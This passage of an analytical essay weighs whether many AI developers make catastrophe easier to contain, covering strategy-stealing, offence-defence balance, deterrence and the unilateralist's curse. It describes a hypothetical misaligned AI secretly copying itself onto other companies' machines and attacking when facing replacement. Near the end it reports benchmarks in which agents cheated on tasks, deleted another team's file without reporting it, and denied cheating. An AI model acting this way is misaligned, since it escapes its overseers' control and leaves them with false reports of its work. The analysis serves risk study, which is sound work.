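Nuclear weapons illustrate the role of luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. But nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, as Bostrom imagines, students could have destroyed cities, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

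Experts can also miss a danger they are looking for. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But for the Castle Bravo test in 1954, physicists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. That is a modest claim, but the hypothesis is very hard to test because it includes no date, so no period of survival could refute it.

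The record since the first atomic bomb is too short to settle the matter. If the chance of a devastating catastrophe had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, humanity would have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for all 81 years. At the same rate, the chance of at least one in the next century would be 63 per cent.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that luck is very difficult to prove and that an urn is a crude model of invention. Technologies build on one another, so researchers might be able to map which lines of work lead towards danger and avoid them. The history of CFCs partly supports this. Molina and Rowland predicted the damage eleven years before anyone published measurements of it, but CFCs had already been on sale for more than four decades when they made the prediction.

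The *Friendly World Hypothesis*, Nielsen's name for a rough converse of Bostrom's view, is that such a technology is extremely unlikely ever to appear. Nielsen used to assume something like this but now has doubts, and imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown and the inhabitants have no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight with a spark and a little oxygen.

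*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) raises the concern that many harmless technologies, rather than a single catastrophic one (a "black ball"), could make society fragile as they accumulate. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals may now need satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If a system needs every one of its parts, and each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with ten parts fails about 10 per cent of the time and one with a hundred parts about 63 per cent. Real systems have spares and substitutes, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

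Manheim accepts that computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. But such designs mainly protect against failures that engineers expect. The internet as a whole kept running through NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure, while companies that had installed the same software stopped work. Manheim also concedes that the argument would fail if new technology favoured robustness over efficiency in every critical system, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find.

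### What historical analogies can establish about AI

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a recent essay in the journal *SuperIntelligence*, lists thirteen ways AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, and matches each with historical examples. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. Cancer cells evade the body's defences and divert its blood supply to themselves.

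One real example is enough to refute the claim that a small group could never overpower a large one, but the list cannot show how likely that outcome is. One reader objected that the essay leaves out the many cases in which defences held. Most animals live long enough to reproduce despite cancer and parasites, and most armies do not overthrow their governments. The list also includes Australia's rabbits, which came to dominate after a small introduction, but the essay does not mention the dozens of earlier introductions that failed.

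A long list can also make weak examples look stronger than they are. Another reader traced the well-known story of a Soviet factory that made huge, useless nails to meet its production target, and it seems to have begun as a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine.

An analogy is more useful if it identifies a mechanism that researchers can look for in AI. Computer worms are a closer comparison than Cortés here, because an AI model is also software that someone could copy between computers. Researchers can test whether an AI system can break into a computer, copy itself there and keep running. They can also check how many organisations rely on the same model and so would share its faults.

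Even the closest analogy differs from advanced AI in an important way. An AI agent might change its methods when administrators block it, which Slammer could not do. But defenders might also be better equipped than in these cases, since the administrators had no AI and the frogs could not study the fungus that was killing them.

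## Arguments for and against containment among several advanced AIs

If several companies and governments have advanced AI and one loses control of its AI, the others will still have theirs. The best-known argument that this would protect people is in AI researcher Paul Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). It concerns *misaligned* AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, unlike *aligned* AI, which does what they intend.

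### Copying a rival's strategy

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow it too, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy, and proving this doesn't require knowing how to play well.

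Christiano applies this idea to a world in which misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of all resources and people control the other 99 per cent, including AI that serves them. The argument has four steps.

1. Divide the people's resources into 99 equal parts, each as large as the misaligned AI's share.
2. Whatever the misaligned AI does to gain long-term influence, a group of people with the same resources can do something equivalent. If it makes money by trading shares and spends the profit on computer chips, so can they.
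3. If all 99 groups do this, the world has 100 equal competitors, and none has a reason to finish ahead of the others.
4. People therefore keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future, and can decide later how to use it.

A majority can also outlaw the misaligned AI, cut off its electricity or seize its computers, which a minority can't do. On this view, 99 per cent is a low estimate.

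The argument is attractive because people don't have to predict what the AI will do, only keep up with it. But step 2 requires them to have aligned AI that is about as capable as the misaligned AI, and to copy its methods quickly. Suppose the misaligned AI finds a way to double its resources every month, and people take six months to understand the method and adopt it. By then the misaligned AI has grown from 1 unit to 64 while people still have 99, so its share has risen from 1 to 39 per cent. Even if people copied it perfectly from then on, its share would stay at 39 per cent.

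People may also want other things more than influence. If they devote a tenth of their resources to competing and the rest to living well, their 9.9 units compete against the AI's 1, and the AI's share rises towards 9 per cent. People could reduce this modest loss by devoting more to competition once they noticed it.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in 2024 that if somebody builds a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as societies have police and armies. In a conversation published by The Hub, he said he expects the good side to be stronger because good people are far more numerous and better funded.

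LeCun was defending *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He thinks wide access speeds up progress, so that "the bad guys always trail behind". Hendrycks and colleagues describe a policy of no restrictions, whose supporters similarly argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons. That is true, but the comparison with police still fails. Police rarely stop a murder in progress and usually arrest the murderer afterwards. This works because one murder leaves the rest of society intact, but it would not work against a single act that killed millions.

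LeCun also relied on evidence about the AI systems of early 2024, which he said did not make biological weapons easier to develop. He conceded that future systems were "a different story". Two years later he still thought fears about AI were overblown, according to *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), which reproduces a speech given at a United Nations conference.

Whether openness helps defenders depends partly on how long secrecy would delay attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this by discounting future harm, counting later harm for less. If attackers obtain a capability at an average rate of λ per year despite restrictions, and the discount rate is ρ, they still do λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm they would have done with immediate access. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an average delay of ten years halves the harm, while an average delay of one year prevents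 only 9 per cent of it. LeCun's case is therefore strongest where determined attackers would soon have the technology anyway. Restrictions may still be worthwhile if they keep it from less determined attackers, or if a given improvement helps attackers much more than defenders.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applied similar reasoning in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that can end with AI killing everyone by 2030. He objected that the scenario lets the leading AI improve rapidly while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. In practice, he argued, other people would also use AI to detect germs early and secure their computers.

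*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. People would rely on the attackers for their defences, and the AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. This is a good answer for that scenario, but not for a world where some of the best AIs are independent of the coalition. A million copies of one model, or several models that cooperate against people, don't give the protection that Buterin has in mind.

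### If one AI in ten were aligned

Christiano and LeCun both assume that most AI is on people's side. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that having many AIs would be safer even if most were not. Suppose each new superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Even if fewer are aligned, people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

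The comparison depends on the chances being independent. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is. But if all ten developers use similar training methods with the same hidden flaw, the AIs may all fail together, and the chance could be as low as the original 10 per cent. Ten hospitals that use the same security program can fail together in the same way, but they can recover by restarting their computers, and nobody could do the equivalent with the AIs.

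The thought experiment is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's argument. If a majority can stop a minority, then the nine misaligned AIs in every ten can stop the aligned one. The nine might not cooperate, since their aims could conflict with each other as much as with humanity's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs. They say that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer. Their preference for many AIs is tentative, and it leaves out the option of not building such systems.

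### Keeping a share and preventing damage

In step 3 of his argument, Christiano treats influence as a fixed total, so one competitor's gain is another's loss. But damage can shrink the total. If a catastrophe destroys half of everything, people can keep 99 per cent of what remains and still be far worse off.

Copying a misaligned AI's actions is also useless against many kinds of harm. If the AI released a new virus, people who released another would keep the competition equal but make the outbreak worse. They would need a vaccine, which may be much harder to make than the virus. Similarly, a country that responded to its neighbour's CFCs by making its own would have kept its share of the refrigerator market but further damaged the ozone layer.

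Christiano acknowledges several exceptions to the assumption, and three concern this kind of damage. One is that people are fragile. They need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas software needs only working computers and power. An AI might therefore survive an attack that its human opponents could not, and they would not offset that advantage by copying the attack.

Another argument against containment is that a minority can threaten something everyone else needs. An AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources might be able to poison the air, and could then demand far more than 1 per cent in return for not doing so. The majority could make the same threat, but it would have little effect on an AI, which doesn't need to breathe.

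The last is recklessness. A risky experiment might have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise double the influence of whoever runs it. An AI that cares only about its expected influence would gain from running it, because that influence would rise from 1 unit to 1.8. People who refuse to run such experiments fall behind. If five groups each run one to keep up, the chance that everyone survives falls to 59 per cent.

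These exceptions do not refute the argument as a claim about long-term influence, but they mean that the argument alone cannot support the containment assumption. That assumption also requires that people can prevent or repair the damage, which depends on how attack compares with defence.

### The balance between attack and defence

The *offence-defence balance* is how hard and costly an attack is compared with preventing it or repairing the damage. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the idea comes from military studies. If every £1 million spent on attack forces others to spend £10 million on defence, defenders with five times the attackers' money will still lose, so LeCun's point about funding is incomplete.

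*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes the balance between attack and defence in computer security as the harm added by one more unit of AI for the attacker, divided by the harm removed by one more unit for the defender. When this ratio is below 1, extra AI helps defence more than attack. In this model, once defenders have begun to use AI, the attacker's AI both strengthens the attack directly and makes existing defences less effective. The second effect grows with the amount defenders have invested, so a ratio measured before the contest starts can be too optimistic about defence.

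More AI on both sides can also shift the balance between attack and defense first one way and then the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this using 2019 work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them separately, and the defender repairs every one it finds. The attacker needs to find one flaw that the defender has missed.

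| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

Halfway through the search, the attacker has far more ways in than at the start, although both sides have improved equally. Only a nearly complete search favours the defender. Defenders can also search a program before its release, an advantage the table doesn't include. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that SQLite's developers fixed it before releasing the affected version.

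A repair also has to reach the computers that need it, as the Slammer worm showed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) predicts that the costs of AI-assisted defence will be spread unevenly, so well-funded organisations may gain while weaker ones and some governments fall further behind. Defence could then have the advantage on average even as many hospitals and water companies became easier to attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes a related criticism of comparing attack with defence, which usually means considering one attacker and one defender. When many AI systems interact, the outcome also depends on rules, institutions and how the systems are connected.

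In biology, the balance probably favours attack over defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for governments, cites a study that reached this conclusion and found that AI might tilt the balance further. In a passage quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains that a germ spreads by itself, while people have to detect it, vaccinate against it and treat the sick. Influenza, myxomatosis and the amphibian fungus fit that description. But the balance varies between germs, as the end of the SARS outbreak shows. The claim is therefore too broad to cover every disease, but it is a reasonable warning about a new one designed to be hard to stop.

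### What careful defenders cannot do

Even a well-funded defender with good technology may be unable to use it. In a January 2022 post that Max Ra quotes on the AI Alignment Forum, the researcher Steven Byrnes lists advantages that an out-of-control AI would have over a well-behaved one. It could steal resources, lie to people, and start wars, pandemics or blackouts. Unlike its opponents, it would not need to coordinate many people who want different things. These abilities directly challenge step 2 of Christiano's argument, because careful people could copy most of them but would refuse to.

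Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, develop the legal side of this. An AI that reliably obeys its owners has to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. An attacking AI could break into other people's servers and run copies of itself there, while a defending AI could not lawfully follow it in without permission. Barten and Martin consider five roles that a defending AI might have:

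| Role | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Private security firm | Few powers outside its clients' own computers |
| Police | Can act only after a crime, and only on its own territory |
| Army | Usually cannot act against its own citizens, and acting abroad may start a war |
| Secret service | Discovery may also escalate a conflict |
| Government or its chief adviser | The constitution, and the need for public consent |

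An attacking AI might gain control through persuasion and legal purchases, committing no crime until it was too late to stop it. Its owner might also want it to take over, or refuse to believe that it was dangerous, and so not let anyone shut it down.

Governments can change some of these limits. They already let health officials quarantine people who have committed no crime. Barten and Martin accept that governments could give defending AIs wider powers, but warn that such powers might be dangerous. Thiessen takes this worry further in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, arguing that an AI guarding a house might need to control a large part of the world, because it would have to stop other AIs from cutting off the power or damaging its hardware from a distance. This goes too far, since the house could have a battery and somebody else could guard the power station, but it fairly describes what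 happens if each defender tries to be safe alone.

Barten and Martin also argue that if an attacker can win in one field that is sufficient for taking over, such as biological weapons, successful defense in every other field is no protection. They call this the *single domain theorem*, although it is close to true by definition. Its practical importance depends on whether such a field exists, which they leave open.

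The principle does help show where extra protection would make a difference. Suppose an attacker can choose between five fields. Four have three independent layers of defence, each stopping 90 per cent of attacks, so one attack in a thousand gets through. The fifth has only one such layer, so one in ten gets through. A capable attacker will choose the fifth, and spending more on the other four will achieve nothing.

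Barten and Martin also list advantages that defenders have. Defenders can raise money openly, hire people, speak with public credibility and work with the authorities, while a fugitive AI would have to do much of this in secret. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain. In a discussion below the post, one of them suggests preparing for both possibilities, because researchers disagree about how powerful AI will become and what it would try to do.

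### Making an attack cost more than it gains

Defenders don't have to stop every attack if they can discourage attackers from trying. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the decision of an AI that weighs outcomes by their probability. Let W be the value it places on a successful attack, F on a failed one, and N on not attacking. Attacking is worthwhile if the probability of success, p, satisfies

pW + (1 − p)F > N, or p > (N − F)/(W − F)

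The table applies this to four situations with made-up values.

| Situation | W | N | F | Attack if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure costs nothing | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Mild punishment for failure | 100 | 50 | 40 | 17% |
| Severe punishment for failure | 100 | 50 | −150 | 80% |
| The AI expects deletion whatever it does | 100 | −150 | −150 | 0% |

Severe punishment makes a large difference in the third row, and having many opponents makes a larger one. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of five independent rivals has only a 59 per cent chance of defeating them all, well below the 80 per cent it would need. A long attack also gives defenders many chances to notice it. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, defenders have a 64 per cent chance of discovering it.

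The last row is the weak point. Barten and Martin argue that an AI facing replacement might attack even with poor odds, because it has nothing to lose. Developers replace their models often. Such attacks would usually fail, but even a failed takeover attempt could cause blackouts or release a germ.

Containment also depends on timing. In the simplest version of the same model, the first AI able to attack succeeds if it finishes its attack before the second AI reaches the same stage and builds a defence. If the attack takes about 30 days, and the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence, the attack will almost certainly fail. If the second AI is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the attack will almost certainly succeed. Several developers at nearly the same level therefore provide much more protection than one leader with many followers far behind.

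Deterrence also requires the attacker to judge its chances correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong, so rivals will probably disagree about who is ahead. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one AI's takeover attempt could draw others into the conflict, and that two misaligned AIs might race to confront people first. In that case, having a rival would give an AI a reason to attack sooner.

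Rival AIs might also protect people for commercial reasons. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines a superintelligence that is too strong for people to punish but has to compete with others for what people produce. An AI that treated its people badly might lose their output to a rival. The protection would disappear if machines could make everything the AIs needed.

### Accidents, misuse and misaligned AI

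Bales separates misuse by malicious people from accidents, and counts an AI pursuing goals that nobody intended as a kind of accident. Misaligned AI is better treated separately when analyzing containment, because such an AI might resist attempts to stop it.

In an ordinary accident, whoever caused the harm usually wants it to stop. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, and its customers willingly gave engineers access to their computers. The legal problems that Barten and Martin describe mostly disappear when the owner asks for help. The assumption that harm can be contained is strongest for these accidents, although it can fail if the accident is very fast or if everyone depends on the system that broke. Deterrence does little against accidents beyond encouraging developers to take more care.

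People who misuse AI hide what they are doing, but most can be deterred because they fear prison and have families and money to lose. LeCun's argument applies well to ordinary fraud and much hacking, where defenders can absorb some losses and learn from them. It applies poorly to biological weapons, because one successful attack may be enough to cause global-scale damage and a few attackers would be willing to die.

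Containing a misaligned AI depends on how many of the other AIs would help people. If only one developer's system had gone wrong, the others could help find it and shut it down. If the same flaw had affected most of them, the defenders might be a minority without knowing it. Barten and Martin give an imaginary example in which containment works. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into other companies' machines. Security systems that it does not control detect the unusual traffic, and people disconnect it. The story is not evidence of how often this would happen, and its outcome depends on the monitors being independent of the AI they watch.

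Reducing one danger from advanced AI can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a highly capable AI might take over if it were misaligned, while an aligned one would give whoever controlled it more power than anyone should have. An AI that follows orders will also follow harmful ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the main catastrophic risks from AI rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one rarely applies to the rest. They also doubt that the first developer of very capable AI could dominate everyone else. If they are right, that danger is removed, but more actors are able to cause the others.

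### Repeated smaller shocks

So far the question has been whether the world could contain one attack or accident. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an *accumulative* one, in which a series of lesser harms, each of which might seem to have been contained, weakens institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

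Bales describes several ways a society could become less able to respond to harm. Responding to one problem uses up money, staff and attention needed for the next. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's health service at times had little capacity left for anything else. A run of disasters can also cause *disaster fatigue*, in which people become defeatist and institutions work less well. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what had gone wrong. Wealthy people who could pay to avoid the harm would have less reason to do anything about it.

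The effect depends on how often the shocks come. Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity to respond, each shock uses up 30, and the society rebuilds 10 a year. If a shock comes every three years, the society recovers fully each time. If one comes every two years, it has 10 fewer units before each shock than it had before the previous one. It can absorb eight shocks but not the ninth, which comes sixteen years after the first and is no larger than the others. More developers could cause this change by making accidents more frequent, even if no accident became worse.

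The example assumes that people learn nothing. Bales notes that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation and so prevent other harms, and banks did have to hold more capital after 2008. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore better as a warning that harm can outpace regulation than as a prediction of collapse. Governments took about two years to agree on the new capital rules and longer to apply them, but NotPetya came only six weeks after WannaCry.

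## How the number of capable actors changes the risk

If every developer of advanced AI is equally risky, it is easy to work out how much the risk grows with their number. Suppose N actors hold advanced AI, and each has a probability p of causing a serious failure in any one year. One actor gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p. For all of them to get through T years, that has to happen NT times, so the chance of at least one failure is

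1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

This is the formula used for introduced species, with one year of one actor's activity in place of one introduction. The table uses p = 0.1 per cent and T = 20 years. Nobody knows the real value of p, so the results are only illustrative.

| Actors | At least one failure in 20 years | At least one failure that escapes, if the rest of the world contains 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
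| 50 | 63% | 9.5% |

A tenfold increase in the number of actors cancels the benefit of containing nine in ten failures. Fifty actors with that level of containment are as dangerous as five with none.

The number of capable actors can also be far larger than the number of AI companies, because anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) modelled a world in which many people could end civilisation with a germ. The median survival time was decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about human behaviour. In a similar calculation, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of making such a germ, which gives civilisation an even chance of ending within 3.8 years.

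These models hold the risk constant, but people would probably act to reduce it after a close call. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, calls the formula naive for this reason. If developers caught an AI competently trying to copy itself out of their computers, they would watch all similar systems more closely. Suppose the first contained failure among the fifty actors led them all to cut p to a tenth of its value. The chance of an escape over 20 years would fall from 9.5 per cent to just under 7 per cent. Most of the remaining risk is the 6.3 per cent chance that the first failure escapes, before anyone has had a warning.

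Rivalry could instead raise p. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race to build superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to cut corners when they are level. This complicates the containment assumption, because closely matched rivals are also the best placed to stop each other's attacks. If p doubled as the number of actors grew from five to fifty, the chance of at least one failure would be 86 per cent instead of 63. More hopefully, in the two-state model, if both states fear losing control of AI enough, each will choose to pause even if the other races.

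### The unilateralist's curse

A larger group can also do more harm through deliberate decisions, even if every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are greater and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides for the whole world, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

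In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead, because its error must be greater than 1. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent.

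| Actors | Someone goes ahead, if V = −1 | If V = −2 | If V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 50 | almost certain | 68% | 6.5% |

The curse is much weaker for initiatives that are obviously terrible, but only if the errors in people's estimates are small compared with the harm. If V is −3 but the errors are also three times as large, the first column applies again. Estimates of what a new AI system might do could easily be that poor.

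The paper's hydrogen bomb example fits the model well. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy did more harm. The paper's example of Thomas Austin's rabbits fits less well because many other settlers had already imported rabbits.

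### Three remedies and an objection

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors share their evidence before deciding. In the model, if the five actors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would wrongly go ahead only about 1 per cent of the time. But people can disagree even after a full discussion, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share.

Actors who cannot talk to each other can still allow for the curse. Each can ask what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake, since its own decision matters only then. If initiatives are equally likely to be good or bad, and their values vary as much as the errors do, each of four actors should go ahead only when its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. The chance that somebody launches an initiative worth −1 then falls from 50 to 9 per cent. An initiative worth +1 still has a 94 per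 cent chance of going ahead, because only one of the four needs to favour it. This method requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are, and all of them to be this cautious.

The remaining remedy is for actors to give up the right to decide alone. If five actors take a majority vote, the chance of wrongly going ahead is 3 per cent. Letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, still reduces it to 16 per cent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain genetic experiments until they could discuss the risks together at Asilomar. Obeying national law is a weaker form of this remedy, because the country most in favour of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

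The outcome of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the ability to act only because they thought it was too dangerous to acquire. A vote among AI developers would leave out everyone who refused to build advanced AI for that reason.

The unilateralist's curse can also block good initiatives when they need everyone's consent, just as any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If each of five developers had an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile pause, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one rejected it. Adding developers raises the risk of a reckless release and also makes a unanimous pause harder to reach.

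*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that deferring to the group would have suppressed some of history's most valuable dissent. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. The essay adds that people already face a lot of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same problem with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote including outsiders might have supported him, and that unilateral successes may simply be easier to remember than failures. One reader of the essay gives a better answer, arguing that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers exposed and were not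 judging the common good.

The objection is strong for people who reveal a danger but much weaker for people who create one. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands for nothing and could have stopped, whereas nobody can take back an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it. A general rule of deference would be bad for AI safety if it silenced an employee who had found a hidden flaw, but that doesn't justify letting each developer decide alone whether to make an irreversible release. The essay acknowledges that weapons technology calls for particular caution, although it describes well-meaning people as a minor part of that problem.

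### Weakest links and best shots

A *public good* is something that benefits everyone, including people who did not help provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other possibilities. With a *weakest-link* good, only the smallest contribution counts. If each family on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Only the largest contribution counts for a *best-shot* good, such as a cure that several laboratories are looking for and only one needs to find.

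Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applied the distinction to countries. One country could protect everybody by building a system to deflect an asteroid, although the book notes that governments may each wait for another to pay. Eradicating a disease requires every country to take part. When health workers eradicated smallpox, Somalia still had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published by Resources, says the world probably could not eradicate smallpox today.

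Adding actors hurts a good that depends on the least careful actor and helps one that depends on the most careful. Suppose each actor's level of care is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Among five actors, the least careful will score 17 on average and the most careful 83. Among fifty, the averages are 2 and 98.

Finding a reliable way to align AI is a best-shot problem, provided that other developers adopt it, but keeping dangerous systems out of use is closer to a weakest-link problem. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous ones.

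Hirshleifer's main result was that people tend to contribute too little to any public good, but the shortfall is smaller when protection depends on the weakest link, because nobody can count on a neighbour to make up for a gap in their own stretch of wall. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. AI developers probably would not respond the same way. A family that neglects the wall saves a little work but loses its own house, whereas a careless developer may gain customers for years before anything goes wrong, if it ever does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, observes that a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the benefit goes to society at large.

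Each developer adds its own accident risk to the total, so a careful developer's extra precautions reduce that total. If one of five equally risky actors halves its p, the chance of a failure in 20 years falls from 9.5 per cent to 8.6 per cent. A strict weakest-link rule would also imply that such precautions are worthless, and Anthropic came close to this view when it dropped its promise to limit risk regardless of what its rivals did. The rule is a good approximation only when one actor is much worse than the rest.

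### How unequal the care is

Suppose four of five actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per year and the fifth has a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one fails within 20 years is 38 per cent. Making the four careful actors perfectly safe would reduce that only to 33 per cent, but making the fifth as careful as the others would reduce it to 9.5 per cent. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* has a more extreme example. If 2,755 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation's median survival time is 251 years. Raising one actor's annual chance to 15 per cent reduces this to 4.2 years.

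The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives some idea of how much current models differ. One of its tests measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

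| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, a gap far too large to be chance. The order among the best models is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8.

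These rates measure acts like deleting a colleague's file, which is far less serious than causing a global disaster, so they can't be used as values of p. But they make it hard to believe that every actor has the same p. Google made both the worst model in the table and one that cheated about an eighth as often, which makes it harder to label a whole developer careless. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. The most vulnerable model would therefore depend on the method an attacker chose. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though Faisal notes that it also sells private ones to AI developers.

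### When actors fail together

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but many firms and public bodies build on the same few models. The Australian public service, for example, increasingly uses Microsoft's Copilot, which relies on OpenAI models, so a flaw in one of those models could affect OpenAI, Microsoft and the public service. Developers who use the same chips or training methods could also share flaws, even if their models are different.

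Some kinds of misbehavior are already common among leading AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five of them on hacking tasks with clear rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. But cheating is not inevitable. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from four developers and found rates as low as zero.

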